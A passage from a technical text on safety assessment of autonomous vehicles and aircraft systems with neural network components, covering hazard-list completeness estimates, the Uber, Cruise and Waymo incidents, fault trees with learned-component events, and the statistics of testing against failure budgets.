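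A hazard type that has appeared only once is also not well understood. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations seen fewer times than a chosen minimum. In the example, types seen exactly once should account for about 2N₂/n = 18/2,000, or 0.9 per cent, of future events. If the assessor wants at least two examples of every type, the types that fall short, including those not yet seen, should account for about 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 per cent of future events.

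The method assumes that events are independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution, which is often untrue of driving. If the log covers June to August, it may contain no school buses, and an estimate of 0.6 per cent would be no guide to September. Moving the fleet to a snowy city or installing new software also changes the distribution. One storm can also produce fifty similar events in an evening, which increases n but adds little information.

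Fixing problems as they appear distorts the estimate in the other direction. A fault that engineers correct after its first appearance never appears again, so it stays in the count of events seen only once. The log should therefore come from one frozen version of the software, or engineers should at least count each version separately.

Analysts must also log every hazardous event and classify the events consistently. A detector that ignores wheelchair users may produce no record when it misses one. If analysts file every such miss under "missed pedestrian", they will find no new types of event, so a developer could make the hazard list look more complete just by using broader categories. The assessor should therefore see the categories before the counting starts.

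### Can a fleet learn its way out?

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that there may be too many rare hazards for testing to find. He compared two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers have seen each kind about ten times and with luck have fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

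The second fleet has a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare events that together make up much of the risk. The two fleets look the same at the start, and each would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If the software did not change, the first fleet's log would contain almost no types seen only once, while the second's would contain about 990. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore be close to zero for the first fleet and 99 per cent for the second. Developers who keep a suitable log can use it to judge whether the tail is heavy.

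Learning from incidents across a fleet is the usual answer to this problem, but it is too slow for very rare hazards. A fix for one robotaxi can go to all of them, whereas a human driver who has a near miss teaches nobody else. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began looking into Waymo's robotaxis in October 2025, they had passed 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. At that rate, a fleet would meet a once-in-ten-million-mile hazard about every five weeks, but a particular once-in-100-billion-mile hazard only about once in 960 years. Koopman's second fleet has 100,000 of these rarer hazards.

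A better reply is that a network does not need separate training for each surprise. Training on people carrying boxes may also help it recognise people carrying ladders. If so, the 100,000 kinds are not separate, and each fix removes more than one. Koopman's arithmetic depends on each fix removing only one. How far training carries over in this way is an empirical question, and it probably differs between kinds of hazard.

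In a more recent essay, Koopman adds that a fix may not work even for the hazard that prompted it, and suggests that this is a particular problem when a single network learns the whole task of driving. He thinks developers are easily a decade away from catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, if they can do it at all. In the meantime, companies rely on remote staff to assist cars, which helps only if the car detects that it needs help.

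### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Three well-documented failures show where hazard lists go wrong. An assessor would want to know whether each hazard was missing from the list, listed but misjudged, or listed but badly handled. The findings below do not include the companies' own lists, so the answers are inferences from what investigators and the companies reported.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Smart Cities Dive's summary was that the car had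 not been programmed to react to jaywalkers.

The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to take over, but she was watching a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

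The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the software's limitations, including its inability to classify and predict the path of a pedestrian crossing mid-block. This was therefore mainly a known hazard that Uber handled badly. Omitting jaywalkers was also an insufficiency of specification that a careful analysis should have found. Uber probably didn't have a proper hazard list, since Fortune (2019) reported that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

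The Cruise case is closer to a misjudgement. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. That November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and reported to NHTSA that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car's normal response to a side collision was to move out of traffic.

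Cruise's engineers had evidently considered what a car should do after a crash, because the software was designed to pull over after some crashes and stay still after others. They misjudged how reliably it could tell the two kinds apart when a person was on the ground. The particular sequence may well have been missing from their list. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving was unlikely to reveal it. An analyst could have identified the sequence on paper by asking the standard STPA question of when moving off after a collision would be hazardous.

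A hazard can occur and still be missing from the incident log. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, so anyone counting hazard types from those reports would have recorded an ordinary collision. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Waymo's recall began with a software change. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that the company's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then set off again too early. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the actions of other road users, and the software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus.

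Waymo's monitoring detected the first known violation on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The violations continued despite the update, which is the kind of quick correction that supporters of fleet learning have in mind. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply.

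On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. In fault tree terms, the car reached the same top event by a different path from the one the recall had dealt with.

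In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but citations undercount the problem, since the first known case in Waymo's recall report did not result in one.

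Waymo clearly knew that passing a stopped school bus was a hazard, since its cars were built to stop. Its engineers misjudged how two features would interact after the August release. The January incident suggests that they also handled the hazard badly after finding it, although the inquiry has not yet established how much of the later trouble had the same cause.

### When an assessor can stop

In all three cases, the hazard was familiar and the problem was in its causes or in the protection against it. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of top events and, for each one, a list of the conditions that can trigger it. The triggering conditions are harder to list completely.

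Two teams can check for missing hazards by working separately and comparing their lists. The number missing can be estimated in the same way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The lists of 21 and 22 hazards that Sulaman and colleagues compared had 13 in common, by the count in their text. This suggests a total of 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36, of which the two lists together contained 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards. Two drafts from the same language model should not count as the work of two teams. A reasonable rule is to continue until a new team adds no hazards in the two highest severity classes and the estimated number missing is below one.

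Another rule is for the assessor to set the highest acceptable rate of new hazard types before testing, then compare it with a rate estimated from the log. The estimate is the number of hazard types seen exactly once divided by the hours driven with the software frozen. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the 10 million miles in the earlier example take 400,000 hours, so 12 such types give a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even with no such types, a log of this length could not support a figure much below 10⁻⁵. The assessor can therefore use the log to find that a list is too short, but not to establish that it is complete enough for a failure budget of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

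The assessor should close an entry only with evidence that the protection works along every known path, including any that involves a remote assistant or safety driver. The list should be reopened for each new software release, city or season. After any incident, the developer should record whether the hazard was missing, misjudged or badly handled, and if it was missing, which method should have found it.

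If a list fails these tests, the developer can narrow the operating domain until it passes. Waymo did this after two other hazards came to light in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its cars' weather limits while it worked on a remedy because they could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving because they could enter closed construction zones there. Conditions can still change around a car that is already on the road, so *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a vehicle should also have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen condition suddenly puts it outside its domain.

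## Putting a learned component into the fault tree

After listing the hazards, analysts take the important ones as top events and draw a fault tree under each. In an aircraft that reads airport signs, or a car that brakes for pedestrians, one branch of the tree leads to a neural network. Engineers disagree about whether analysts can treat "the network gives a wrong answer" as a basic event with a probability, as they can with "the pump fails".

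### Does a neural network have a failure rate?

The argument against giving a learned component a failure probability is that a trained network is deterministic, so its errors are systematic, like those of any other program. On this view, a probability such as 10⁻⁴ treats a design flaw as if it were hardware wear. Pai notes that ARP4761A, aviation's recommended practice for safety assessment, considers only hardware failures as basic events in a numerical fault tree. According to Delseny and colleagues, ISO 26262 makes a similar distinction for cars, addressing both random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software.

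The argument in favour is that the inputs vary even though the network does not, so there is some probability that the network gets the next image wrong. In Pai's formula, introduced earlier, that probability is the sum of P(x) · w(x) over all inputs, where P(x) is the chance of meeting input x, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

Pai proves that this probability is the same thing as the generalisation error, which machine learning engineers already estimate. The generalisation error is the average loss over all the inputs the network could meet, where the loss is a score for how bad each answer is. The simplest score, called zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it is identical to w(x). If y stands for the correct answer to x, the proof takes four lines:

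```
Generalisation error = Σ over x and y of  P(x, y) · w(x)
                     = Σ over x of  w(x) · [Σ over y of P(x, y)]
                     = Σ over x of  w(x) · P(x)
                     = P(failure)
```

The first line is the definition of an average. The second takes w(x) outside the inner sum, because it depends only on the input. The third adds up the probabilities of x occurring with each possible y, which gives the probability of x. The share of wrong answers on a representative test set therefore estimates the number needed for the fault tree.

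The analyst should give misses and false alarms separate basic events, each with its own error rate, because their consequences can differ in severity. In Delseny and colleagues' example of a pedestrian detector, missing a person is catastrophic, while braking when nobody is there is only major. Zero-one loss does not capture this difference because it counts all wrong answers equally.

The analyst also needs a failure rate per hour, but a test gives errors per image or per object. Delseny and colleagues convert between them by estimating how often the network has something to recognise. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. It would fail 60 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it might meet one obstacle a minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it might meet one an hour.

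Developers expect a network to make errors, can often count them on a test set, and usually cannot remove them one at a time. In conventional software, engineers correct a fault once they find it. This difference answers the objection that the formula would give conventional software a failure probability too.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest that systems with learned components could have better safety cases than those with conventional software, for which engineers usually calculate no probabilities. They propose using an upper bound on the network's error in the hazard calculation, which is more cautious than using the measured error, and adding the chance that the computer running the network breaks down. They acknowledge that the bounds then available for deep networks were orders of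 magnitude away from the measured errors.

A more serious objection is that an average can hide how the errors are distributed. Suppose a sign detector misses two in 10,000 of the signs that aircraft encounter across all airports. It might miss every sign at one small airport, which accounts for those two in 10,000, and none anywhere else. The detector would satisfy the fault tree, because aviation's limits are averages, but crews at that airport would have no protection. A pump with the same failure probability would not have its failures concentrated at one airport.

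The probability is therefore well defined, but it is not enough on its own. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but also wants other evidence of the model's performance. In an illustrative hazard table for an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues grade "runway not detected" as major and allow the learned component a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They would also require its developers to follow a software process suited to that severity.

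### From the hazard to a budget

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents an assessment of this kind, which Pai reworked the following year. Pai believes the reworked version is the first to systematically connect a system's safety objectives to the performance required of a learned model.

The system is the one from the introduction, which looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. When the learned component confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

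The system has little time to confirm a sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The design requires detection from no more than 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds of travel. The confirmation software uses 12 successive images.

If the system fails to warn the crew, the aircraft could enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or stray onto a road. However, the pilots are also looking for signs, and the alert is an extra protection in case they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore graded both loss of the alert and malfunction of the alert as minor, with a failure budget of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai's tree for a malfunction, slightly simplified, looks like this:

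```
Malfunction of the alert (top event)              budget 10⁻³ per flight hour
└── OR
    ├── Flight warning system malfunctions
    ├── Other random hardware failures
    └── Braking controller malfunctions
        └── Learned component malfunctions        budget 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight
            (misses a sign or reports a false one)
```

Pai follows normal practice and leaves errors in the conventional code of the controller and warning system out of the tree. The tree includes the learned component as a basic event representing insufficient performance, so that component is the only software in the chain with an assigned probability.

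Over a four-hour flight, 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³, and the learned component's budget is a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight and could miss either, so Dmitriev and colleagues halve the component's budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The halved figure is in effect a budget for each sign, although Pai still describes it as a budget per flight.

### From the budget to a test score

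The next step is to find how often the network can miss the sign in a single image. The confirmation software reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss rate p, the binomial formula gives the probability of this:

P(sign missed) = Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

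C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. For seven misses, for example, it is 792. The sum rises steeply with p:

| Chance of missing the sign in one image | Chance of missing it altogether |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻³ |

The network can therefore miss the sign in up to about 12.4 per cent of images and still meet the budget. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin, which lowers the calculated chance of missing a sign to a quarter of the budget. The maximum miss rate also depends on how many detections the software requires. It would be about 17 per cent if the software required five detections instead of six, and about 8 per cent if it required seven.

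These figures become requirements that a machine learning team can work with. The true generalisation error on images containing a sign must be at most 0.124, and the miss rate on the test set must be at most 0.1, which is the same as a recall (the share of signs detected) of at least 0.9. Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This requirement is odd because a network with exactly the permitted miss rate would exceed the ratio for about one sign in nine, even if the images were independent.

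The test set also has to be large enough for the measured miss rate to be close to the true one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average from a sample is far from the true average:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent samples and ε is the largest acceptable difference. Pai takes ε as 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and allows a one in a thousand chance of a larger difference. Solving for n gives

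n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The inequality does not depend on how the errors are distributed, so it may require more samples than necessary. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number, and with the same tolerances it would be about 6,800. Halving ε would quadruple either number.

A dataset of 26,393 images is small for machine learning, but these samples must represent the whole operating domain and be independent, so twelve images of the same sign from the same approach don't count as 12 samples. If each encounter with a sign yields one independent sample, and an aircraft encounters two signs per flight, collecting them would take about 13,000 flights.

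### Pai's corrections and the method's limits

Pai's main correction to the 2024 analysis is to separate a missing alert from loss of the alerting function. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated the two as the same event and listed only a false alert as a malfunction. But an alert can be missing when every part of the system is available and working, because the network has not recognised the sign. An engineer who classed this as a loss might try to prevent it with more reliable electronics, which would not help the network recognise signs.

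Pai also moved the confirmation software into the learned component. Dmitriev and colleagues had placed it in the braking controller and called it "tracking", although it only counts detections. Keeping it with the network makes sense because the network's permissible error rate depends on the counting rule.

The third change was to replace the earlier analysis's Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified here, with a binomial formula. The earlier analysis arrived at a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image, with five detections needed for confirmation. Under the binomial formula, those values give a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, twice the budget for one sign.

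Pai's calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. In the extreme case, the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, so a miss rate of 10 per cent per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the budget. The true figure depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which the binomial formula does not account for.

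Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets requirements. Engineers must then verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images, and if it meets all the requirements, including the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit on missed signs, it does not matter that the requirements came from a simplified model. This is reasonable, but it means that a network's score on single images is not evidence that the component meets its budget. The team would still have to show directly that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, and whether testing can establish rates this low is a separate problem.

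The calculation leaves out false alarms, so a detector that reported a sign in every image would meet all the requirements on misses. Pai says this omission makes the present requirements too optimistic, and suggests extending the method with a multinomial model, which could handle several kinds of error at once. Including false alarms would also make the counting rule harder to choose, because a lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

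Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, and that the images reach the network in order and uncorrupted. An analyst could add violations of some of these assumptions to the tree as separate basic events. This is harder for the assumption about similar objects, because the analyst would have to know which objects the network confuses with a sign.

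### Giving functional insufficiencies their own events

Pai's basic event combines every reason the network might miss a sign. That is enough to set a budget, but it does not help an engineer decide what to fix. Marc Zeller of Siemens developed a more detailed kind of tree. *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) presents it as a way to analyze malfunctions and functional insufficiencies together.

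The method builds on component fault trees, in which each part of the system has its own tree. A part's tree shows how failures at its inputs and internal failures lead to failures at its outputs. The analyst connects the trees in the same way as the parts, and can reuse a camera's tree in another project that has the same camera.

Zeller adds a second kind of basic event, called a deficiency, which combines a functional insufficiency with the conditions that trigger it. For example, a network may be poor at recognising people in dim light, with dim light as the triggering condition. This matches the structure of Pai's formula, in which w(x) represents what the network cannot do and P(x) represents how often the situation arises.

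Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes a trial of the method on PANORover, a vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes it as a self-driving toy vehicle. The vehicle measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network called YOLO, and combines the results. The analysts considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and built a tree for each component from the actuators back to the sensors.

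The much smaller tree below shows how the method works. We assume that the rover stops if either the camera or the ultrasonic sensor detects a person.

```
Rover hits a person (top event)
└── AND
    ├── Camera and network miss the person
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Camera breaks                               failure
    │       └── Network misses people in dim light          deficiency
    └── Ultrasonic sensor misses the person
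        └── OR
            ├── Sensor breaks                               failure
            └── Soft clothing absorbs the sound             deficiency
```

This tree has four minimal cut sets, since either event on the camera side can combine with either event on the ultrasonic side. An ordinary fault tree would contain only the one in which both sensors break. The cut set most likely to matter is the one in which nothing has broken but a person is wearing a thick coat at dusk. The two mixed cut sets, in which only one sensor has broken, are also useful because they show that a broken ultrasonic sensor is more dangerous in dim light. The designer might respond by making the rover stop if that sensor breaks after dark.

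In the rover study, the analysts used cut sets this way to find hazards that lacked sufficient protection. Zeller reports that the method was feasible and that different experts could work on different components, but does not compare it with another method. The analysis was purely qualitative, and Zeller says that no approach to quantifying deficiencies was yet available. Zeller also says that it is sometimes better to show an insufficiency and its trigger as separate events. This would make probabilities easier to assign, because analysts could estimate how often it is dark or raining from weather records, and how often the network fails in those conditions from tests.

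Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tries to supply such numbers by converting fault trees into Bayesian networks, in which each event's probability depends on the events linked to it. An ordinary fault tree treats an event as either happening or not, but a Bayesian network can represent light, moderate and heavy rain, each with its own effect on detection. In Dai's case study of object detection, given that detection had failed, the probability of adverse weather was about 46 per cent and that of occlusion (something blocking the view of the object) was about 59 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because both conditions can be present at once. They help an engineer decide what to investigate first, but they do not measure how often detection fails, which a failure budget requires.

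### Hazards worse than minor

The aircraft example has one of the budgets that are easiest to meet in aviation. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a similar sign detector, also grades the detector's failures as minor as long as the pilot watches the surroundings and keeps full control. If the same detector supplied information to a system that steered the aircraft by itself, with nobody to notice the detector's mistakes, it could need development assurance level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

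Pai's arithmetic makes a stricter budget look easy to meet. A catastrophic failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a million times lower than the limit for a minor one. Reducing the budget for each sign by the same factor gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to the binomial formula, the network would meet this by missing the sign in 1.6 per cent of images instead of 12.4 per cent, so cutting the network's miss rate by a factor of about eight would cut the system's by a factor of a million. Nearly all of that improvement comes from multiplying the miss rates of successive images as if they were independent. A modest amount of correlation might use up the margin for a minor hazard, and it would make the result for a catastrophic one meaningless.

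Even with a better network, the design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. Pai describes it as a single-channel architecture, in which the failure of any element disables the whole chain.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) draw a fault tree with a much stricter budget for a system with learned components on a freight train with no staff on board. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and its budget is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Like Pai, they include the neural network's remaining errors in the calculation but leave out mistakes in conventional software, because they assume its developers will follow the strictest railway process. They conclude from published performance data that a single learned channel cannot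 meet the budget. Their design uses three pairs, each combining a neural network with conventional image processing. If the channels fail independently, the calculated hazard rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A flight management system combines the three results and directs the autopilot. Loss of steering and incorrect steering are both catastrophic, so the system needs level A assurance.

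Paul and colleagues list two ways the networks could contribute to these hazards. A network may give a wrong answer when noise or tilt slightly distorts an image, or an input filter may reject an unfamiliar image and leave the network with no answer. The table describes the causes and effects of these failures but does not give their probabilities. The example network's test results suggest that an overall figure would hide large differences between conditions. Although the network was trained on images from all conditions, its mean squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud.

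These outputs are also harder to classify as right or wrong, since an estimated distance from the centre line is almost never exactly correct. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes an "exceedance rate", the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold. In Pai's formula, w(x) becomes 1 when the estimate is too far off to be safe. The analyst must then justify the threshold, which may depend on the aircraft's speed and the runway's width. Dalla Corte does not convert this rate into a failure probability per flight hour, leaving that to future work.

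Delseny and colleagues suggest comparing a model's error rate with the risk the system can accept. If the error rate is much lower, ordinary software mistakes dominate and the existing standards are enough. If the two are similar, the developers have to control both the model's errors and their own mistakes. If the error rate is much higher, a more rigorous development process will not solve the problem, and the designer needs a protection independent of the model. Pai's counting rule does not qualify, because all 12 answers it counts come from the same network.

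## Testing whether the component meets its failure budget

The fault tree for the airport sign detector set a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which means the detector may miss at most one in 5,000 of the signs it encounters. The direct way to check this is to take the finished detector past a large number of signs and count the misses. A stricter budget requires more signs, and the strictest budgets require more than any test could include.

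### The failure-free test rule

Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A clean run is convincing only if a detector that exceeded its budget would have been unlikely to achieve it. Engineers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives

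n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

For the sign detector, the rule requires 3 / (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 15,000 encounters without a failure, or about 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. (The 26,393 samples calculated earlier were for measuring the miss rate on single images.) For a catastrophic failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

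Engineers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a detector with a miss rate above the budget had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the detector meets its budget.

A good component can easily fail such a test. By Pai's calculation, a network that meets its requirement on single images would miss a sign with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A detector that achieved this would get through 15,000 encounters without a miss only 47 per cent of the time. If the rules allowed one miss, the test would need about 23,700 encounters, and the same detector would pass 67 per cent of the time. A team that retrains and retests after each failure should report how many attempts it made, because a detector right at the limit has a one in 20 chance of passing each test.

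Like the earlier sample-size calculation, the rule assumes that the encounters are independent and representative of the operating domain. The software must also stay the same throughout, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out for driverless cars.

Finally, the testers must notice every failure. This is easy with a sign at a known position, but harder with a function that intervenes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The assessor has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that could itself be wrong.

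### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest budgets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the problem of testing conventional software against a very small failure budget. Its example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

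Engineers had hoped to avoid lengthy testing by correcting each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years.

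Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing has diminishing returns because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. For a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

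They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing will survive another s hours with probability t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of completing another 1,000.

The budget of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not absurdly strict, because it still allows about a one in ten chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in its whole life, which is only a thirtieth of the 3 billion hours that the test requires.

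A developer's good record is not enough to show that a component meets its failure budget. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next system will not be reliable enough.

The arithmetic of testing applies unchanged to learned software because it does not depend on how the software was made. Butler and Finelli, like Pai, attribute the apparent randomness of a program's errors to its inputs.

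A programmer can often correct one fault in a conventional program without changing the rest, but retraining a neural network can change parameters throughout it and create errors on inputs it previously handled correctly. Test results from before the retraining then no longer apply directly.

Developers of learned software also cannot argue, as developers of conventional software can, that their program may contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that good development practice is evidence that a program is free of faults, but not direct evidence for any particular failure rate. A short conventional program might be fault-free, but nobody expects this of a network that classifies images, and Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the network's failure probability cannot fall below some small minimum.

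Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target is 16 days. This exception is relevant to the sign detector, which is used rarely. If missing a sign were catastrophic, the budget would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign, and the test would need 15 billion encounters. A thousand computers, each taking 1.2 seconds per encounter, could simulate them in about seven months.

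Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini say in the 2011 article that fast simulation shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. If the component uses a camera, the simulated images must also affect the network as real ones would and include rare conditions in the right proportions, even those that occur once in a billion encounters. Littlewood and Strigini also hold that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting a common misreading that they had fixed it at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

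### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a component before the test. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports and using the least favourable prior consistent with them.

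Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just above p. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

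confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting the confidence to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

In their example, p is the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a car 100 times safer. The ordinary rule requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million, but one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The method requires fewer miles than the ordinary rule only if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 50 per cent.

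If an assessor were already 90 per cent confident that the sign detector achieves its design figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the test would need about 5,000 encounters instead of 15,000. The same confidence that a system achieves a failure rate 100 times lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour would reduce the test from 3 billion hours to 750 million, which is still impossible to run.

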